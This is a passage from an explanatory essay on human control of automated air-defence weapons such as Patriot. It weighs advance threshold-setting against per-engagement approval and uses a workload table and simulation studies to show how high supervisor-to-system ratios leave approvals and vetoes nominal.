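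On this view, commanders exercise most of their judgement beforehand, when they decide where the system may operate, what it may fire at and how certain an identification must be. That makes the person who sets the certainty threshold responsible for every identification that passes it. The base-rate calculation is even more important at this stage, because a threshold that looks strict in testing can let through more harmless objects than real targets in the field.

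The argument is weaker where friendly or civilian aircraft are also flying. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for conditions in Iraq.

#### Each approval must be informed

The opposing view is that a person should understand and approve each use of force. The board recommended more operator control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley describes effective supervision as soldiers making the final firing decisions without uncritically accepting the machine's recommendations. By that standard, clicking to approve counts as judgement only if the person had the evidence, time to consider it and a real chance to refuse.

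This protects against errors like the mislabelling of the Tornado, but it can prevent a defensive weapon from firing in time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

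#### Some ratios make both nominal

Vetoes and approvals lose their value if the supervisor has no time to examine the identification. Suppose each weapon system produces 68 flags in 10 hours, and a proper check takes the full minute available.

| Systems per supervisor | Share of the supervisor's time spent checking | Flags followed by another within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 percent | 11 percent |
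| 5 | 57 percent | 43 percent |
| 10 | 113 percent | 68 percent |

The last column assumes that flags arrive at random. With 10 systems, one person can't check everything. With five, utilization stays below 70 percent, but another flag would still arrive during more than 40 percent of checks. That second flag would have to wait or be checked hurriedly, and under a veto arrangement the system might fire before anyone had examined the flag.

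Real attacks would probably bunch the flags together and make this worse. Evidence from simulations supports this. Cummings and colleagues report that people supervising missiles in flight performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, and knew less about the situation. Those participants were replanning missions, so 16 should not serve as a general limit for decisions to fire.

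This argument about ratios is the most useful of the three for planning, because an armed force can test it without first settling the ethical dispute. As with summaries, the force can plant wrong labels in a simulator, using the proposed number of systems and a realistic base rate, and count how many the supervisors reject in the busiest minutes. If supervisors approve wrong labels about as often as right ones, their decisions add almost no protection. The force then has to give each person fewer systems or restrict automatic firing to places where it can keep out friendly and civilian traffic.
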